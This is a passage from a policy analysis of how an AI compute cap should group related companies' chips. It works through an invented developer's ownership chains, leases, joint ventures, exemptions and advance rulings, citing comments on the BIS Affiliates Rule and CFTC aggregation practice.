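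The treaty should not let governments cite confidentiality to withhold information from the regulators who need it. From April 1990 the Bank of England relied on British secrecy laws to keep news of BCCI's problems from spreading, and depositors went on trusting BCCI.

Some checks don't require the parties to share their full records. For example, a lead state may want to know whether the chips a supplier sold to a group match those that inspectors found abroad. Private set intersection lets two parties find the serial numbers that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. If the supplier sold the group 50,000 chips and only 47,000 match the inspectors' lists, the lead state can ask the group where the other 3,000 are.

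## One group counted under different rules

Arden, an invented AI developer, illustrates how much a firm's total can depend on the aggregation rule. The cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents, called chips here for short, and 290,000 chips have some connection to Arden:

- The parent company owns and uses 60,000.
- A wholly owned subsidiary owns and uses 30,000.
- Arden owns 60 percent of a holding company with no chips, which owns 60 percent of a company with 20,000.
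- Arden owns 20 percent of an SPV that has 50,000 and leases them all to Arden.
- Arden and another developer, Brook, each own half of a joint venture with 40,000.
- Arden rents 15,000 from each of four unrelated cloud companies, or 60,000 in total.
- An independent laboratory puts its 30,000 into a joint training run, and Arden will receive the weights.

If every legal entity has its own cap, Arden complies easily, because its largest single holding is the parent's 60,000. The other rules give these totals:

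| Chips | Owned above 50% | Owned 50% or more | By equity share | Control plus use | Control, use and partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Subsidiary | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Company under the holding company | 20,000 | 20,000 | 7,200 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| SPV | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Joint venture | 0 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 or 40,000 | 20,000 or 40,000 |
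| Four clouds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Laboratory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| **Total** | **110,000** | **150,000** | **127,200** | **240,000 or 260,000** | **270,000 or 290,000** |

The two ownership columns test each link in a chain separately, while the equity column multiplies the ownership stakes along the chain. In the last two columns, the joint venture adds 20,000 to the count if its records show that Arden uses half the chips, and 40,000 if it has no reliable records.

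### Which choice moves the total most

Counting the chips Arden uses as well as those it owns adds 110,000 chips from the SPV and the cloud providers. The joint venture, the company under the holding company and the laboratory together add at most 90,000. For a developer that bought all its chips through subsidiaries, only the definition of the group would affect the count. But Arden's heavy use of other companies' chips is realistic. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from SpaceX.

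Counting chips by use still depends on grouping related companies. If each entity had its own cap, Arden's subsidiary could sign the SPV lease, giving it 80,000 chips, and a new Arden company could rent the 60,000 from the cloud providers. No Arden company would have more than 80,000.

A smaller change can also determine whether Arden complies. If the ownership test multiplied stakes, the first column would exclude the 20,000 chips of the company under the holding company. The total would then be 90,000, which is within the cap.

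Companies could easily make this mistake. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies, made it in its comment on the Affiliates Rule. In its example, one listed company owns 30 percent of a business and a second owns 25 percent. The council reasoned that if a third listed company owned half of the second, the 25 percent stake would count as only 12.5 percent, and the total would fall to 42.5 percent. Under the rule, the full 25 percent counts and the total stays at 55 percent. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that BIS had given no examples for complex, multi-tiered companies. A compute cap should include worked examples for chains, leases and joint ventures.

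### How Arden could respond

If each entity had its own cap of 100,000 chips, Arden would not need to restructure. The parent, the subsidiary, the company under the holding company, the SPV and the joint venture could together buy another 300,000 chips before they all reached their caps.

Under the test for ownership above 50 percent, Arden is 10,000 chips over the limit. It could remove 20,000 chips from its total by reducing its stake in the holding company from 60 to 50 percent. If the test is 50 percent or more, Arden would have to reduce that stake to 49 percent and also sell a single share of the joint venture. Either way, its total would be 90,000, and it could keep using the same chips under contract.

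Under counting by equity, each chip the parent sells to the SPV and leases back reduces Arden's total by 0.8. Arden is 27,200 chips over the limit, so it would need to move 27,200 / 0.8 = 34,000 chips. Its total would then be exactly 100,000, again without any loss of computing power.

The control-plus-use rule is the first of these that would force Arden to use less compute. It counts 240,000 chips toward Arden's total, so Arden would have to give up 140,000 to comply. Ending the SPV lease and all four cloud contracts would remove 110,000. Leaving the joint venture would remove another 20,000, but Arden would still have to sell or switch off 10,000 of its own chips.

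Arden would then have a strong reason to rely on the laboratory. It could pay the laboratory to expand from 30,000 chips to 100,000 and take a copy of any model they trained together. The rule on joint runs prevents this, though Arden could still license a model that the laboratory had planned and trained by itself.

### The cost of counting too much

A wide rule can also restrict firms that have no way to combine their compute. Suppose an investment fund owns the other 80 percent of Arden's SPV and 80 percent of a similar SPV that leases 60,000 chips to Arden's rival. Both ownership tests would give the fund a total of 110,000 chips, although it trains no models. One SPV would have to switch off chips because of what the other had leased out. Counting chips against their users, the choice that raises Arden's total most, avoids this because Arden and its rival would each be responsible only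 for the chips it uses.

The US-China Business Council objects that the Affiliates Rule adds up the stakes of unrelated minority owners but does not cover a company whose 49 percent owner has full operational control. The council wants the rule to apply only when a single listed owner holds at least half of a company or otherwise controls it. The council's members would benefit from a narrower rule, but the proposal would also cover the company with the 49 percent owner, and it is close to the combination of tests recommended here for a compute cap.

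Counting all of the joint venture's chips toward both owners mainly hurts Brook, the other partner. Arden is far over the cap whether the venture adds 20,000 chips or 40,000. But if Brook has 70,000 chips of its own, adding half the venture's chips keeps it under the cap at 90,000, while adding all of them puts it over at 110,000. Brook could break the cap because the venture kept poor records, even if Brook never used more than its half. The regulator should give a venture time to install proper records before charging all the chips to both owners.

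The rule for joint training runs can put a small firm over the cap while a larger one complies, because it counts the whole run toward each partner's total. If Arden cut its fleet to 80,000 chips and put them all into a run to which the laboratory added 10,000, Arden's total would be 90,000, which is under the cap. The laboratory would have only 30,000 chips, but its total would be 110,000, which is over the cap, because the 20,000 chips it kept for other work would be added to the 90,000 in the run. A reasonable fix would be to count only a small partner's own chips if that partner may run the finished model but not train it further.

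Small firms could also have trouble renting chips. If Arden bought 12 percent of a start-up and provided most of its money, the regulator would presume that Arden controls the start-up. If Arden were already at its cap, the start-up could not rent any chips until it rebutted that presumption. Some founders would turn down Arden's money for that reason. That may be good for competition if they have other investors, but otherwise the start-up may never start operating.

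### Evidence from the Affiliates Rule

No published study appears to have measured how many firms an aggregation rule has deterred from renting compute or working together. The closest evidence is the comments on the Affiliates Rule, most of which come from businesses that wanted BIS to delay or narrow the rule.

Three estimates all indicate that the rule covers many more companies than the lists do. WireScreen (2025), which sells ownership data, counted more than 20,000 affected Chinese entities, compared with about 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. Its count includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, so the number still trading must be lower. Kharon, another data company, found many thousands of unlisted affiliates, including hundreds in major trade and finance centers such as the EU. The Semiconductor Industry Association put the number at thousands and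 possibly tens of thousands, many of them in unrelated, non-sensitive businesses.

These counts show how many companies the definition reaches, but not how many of them posed no risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected only 35 requests for exclusion a year. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025) calls the agency's estimate of 245 extra license applications a "substantial under-estimate" but gives no figure of its own. The rule was in force too briefly to settle the question. BIS has not answered the comments and, according to Crowell & Moring, did not consider them when it extended the suspension in November 2026.

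There is better evidence that checking ownership is expensive. The US-China Business Council says data providers charge "substantial six-figure fees" for ownership screening. The National Foreign Trade Council warns that cautious exporters would recheck each customer before every shipment in case its ownership had changed. Three associations of American universities and research institutions, AAU, APLU and COGR, expect the costs to fall disproportionately on smaller institutions with few compliance staff. These predictions come from parties that would have to pay, but a fixed fee does weigh more on a small organization.

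A compute cap would avoid much of this burden. An exporter has to investigate strangers, often in countries with poor records, while Arden already knows that it owns 60 percent of its holding company. The cap should therefore make Arden responsible for declaring this accurately. A cloud company would have to record Arden's answer and respond to obvious contradictions, but should not be liable for a lie it had no reason to suspect. This division of responsibility would matter most to small cloud companies.

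Clouds would also need time to prepare. *Request for Meeting Regarding the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026), from the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, explains that official guidance, ownership data, screening software and testing must happen in sequence, so a delay in one delays those after it. But a long transition would give Arden time to sell its holding-company stake. The regulator could give clouds several months to build their systems while counting Arden's group as it stood when the government announced the cap, adjusted only for genuine sales.

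### What exemptions would open up

An exemption can separate a passive investor from the companies it owns without weakening the definition for everyone else. If the fund that owns the two SPVs could show that it develops no AI, has no say over the workloads and receives only rent, the regulator would treat the SPVs as unrelated. This would be a serious loophole if the cap counted chips by owner, because Arden could find ten such funds to own chips for it. But when the cap counts chips by use, the leased chips still count against Arden.

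The limits on futures trading show how an exemption can grow. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, had long refused passive investors a general exemption and preferred narrow ones. According to the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), the agency proposed in 2013 to let an owner with 10 to 50 percent of a company claim independence by filing a notice. An owner with more than half would have had to apply and wait for a decision. The owned company could not be part of the owner's consolidated accounts, and its positions, apart from genuine hedges, could not exceed 20 percent of any limit.

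The final rule dropped the separate procedure for majority owners, and Cadwalader notes that an exemption takes effect as soon as the owner files its notice. CFTC staff later relaxed the notice requirement. According to Ropes & Gray (2025), staff will not recommend action against an owner that waits to file until the CFTC or an exchange asks, as long as it then files within five business days. They also will not enforce the duty to combine "substantially identical" trading strategies unless somebody willfully evades the limits. This relief began in 2017 as a series of temporary letters and now lasts until the CFTC writes a new rule.

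Three industry associations, FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG (2025), argued that ending the relief would impose substantial costs "with no discernible benefit" to the CFTC. They may be right about futures, where the CFTC can ask for a notice when it sees a large position. But a compute regulator that didn't know which companies claimed to be independent might not know which chips to ask about. Every exemption should therefore appear in the compute register before it takes effect.

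Even with the 20 percent condition, a developer could still use exemptions for majority-owned companies to evade the cap. The company under Arden's holding company has 20,000 chips, exactly 20 percent of the cap. If Arden set up five such companies and claimed independence for each, it would have 100,000 chips outside its total, equal to the entire cap. This is another reason to deny exemptions to developers that own half or more of a company. A fund with no models of its own is a better candidate for an exemption because it has nothing to gain from combining the companies' research.

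Exemptions based on location or legal form are also risky. The Business Software Alliance asked BIS to consider an exception or delay for subsidiaries registered in certain groups of mostly friendly countries. If a compute cap had such an exception, Arden could register its next company in one of those countries without changing who directs the chips. The Affiliates Rule also came with a temporary license covering some joint ventures with American or allied partners. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that BIS had not clarified what counts as a joint venture. If a compute cap exempted joint ventures without defining them, Arden could also call its SPV a joint venture, reducing its total from 240,000 to 170,000.

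### Advance rulings

An advance ruling would let Arden and Brook find out whether their records are good enough before they buy chips. The ruling would determine whether the joint venture adds 20,000 or 40,000 chips to Arden's count. At $2 an hour per chip, the difference is worth about $350 million a year in rent, so the companies could easily afford to prepare a detailed request.

The Affiliates Rule already includes a similar procedure. If an exporter applies for a license and BIS finds that listed parties own less than half of the customer, BIS returns the application with a note that no license is needed. It may also publish the finding for other exporters. A compute regulator could publish its reasoning without naming the parties, so a small firm with a similar structure would not have to pay for its own ruling.

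A company covered by the Affiliates Rule because of its owners can ask for an exclusion, but its chances seem poor. The committee that decides can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, but it must vote unanimously to change an entry to exclude an affiliate. The US-China Business Council says listed companies have seldom won removal through this process, and asks BIS to publish criteria such as operational independence. A compute regulator should publish its criteria from the start and let one official decide ordinary cases, subject to appeal.

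The council also proposes a safe harbor for exporters that collect company records, a report from a data provider and a sworn statement from the customer. Exporters could rely on these documents for 365 days unless credible contrary information appeared. A similar period would work for a cloud company checking a tenant, but it would be too long for Arden, which could get a favorable ruling on an SPV with no tenant in January and lease all 50,000 chips in February. Arden's ruling should lapse as soon as the ownership, contracts or use of the chips differ from what it told the regulator.

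Arden could also use rulings to search for the easiest way around the cap. If the regulator answered hypothetical questions, Arden could ask about a 20 percent stake, then 15, then 12, until it found one that kept a company out of the group. The regulator should rule only on planned transactions with named parties and draft contracts, and should be able to consider related requests together.

A deadline for the regulator creates a similar problem. The council asked BIS to aim to decide routine applications within 15 days and to issue an interim "no-action" notice if it missed that target. Such a notice would help a small start-up, but Arden could submit dozens of complicated requests and hope the regulator ran out of time. Approval by default should therefore cover only rentals and partnerships below 1 percent of the cap, or 1,000 chips, counted across the whole group, though the exact threshold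 is a judgment. The regulator would still have a deadline for larger requests, but Arden could not add the chips until it received an answer.
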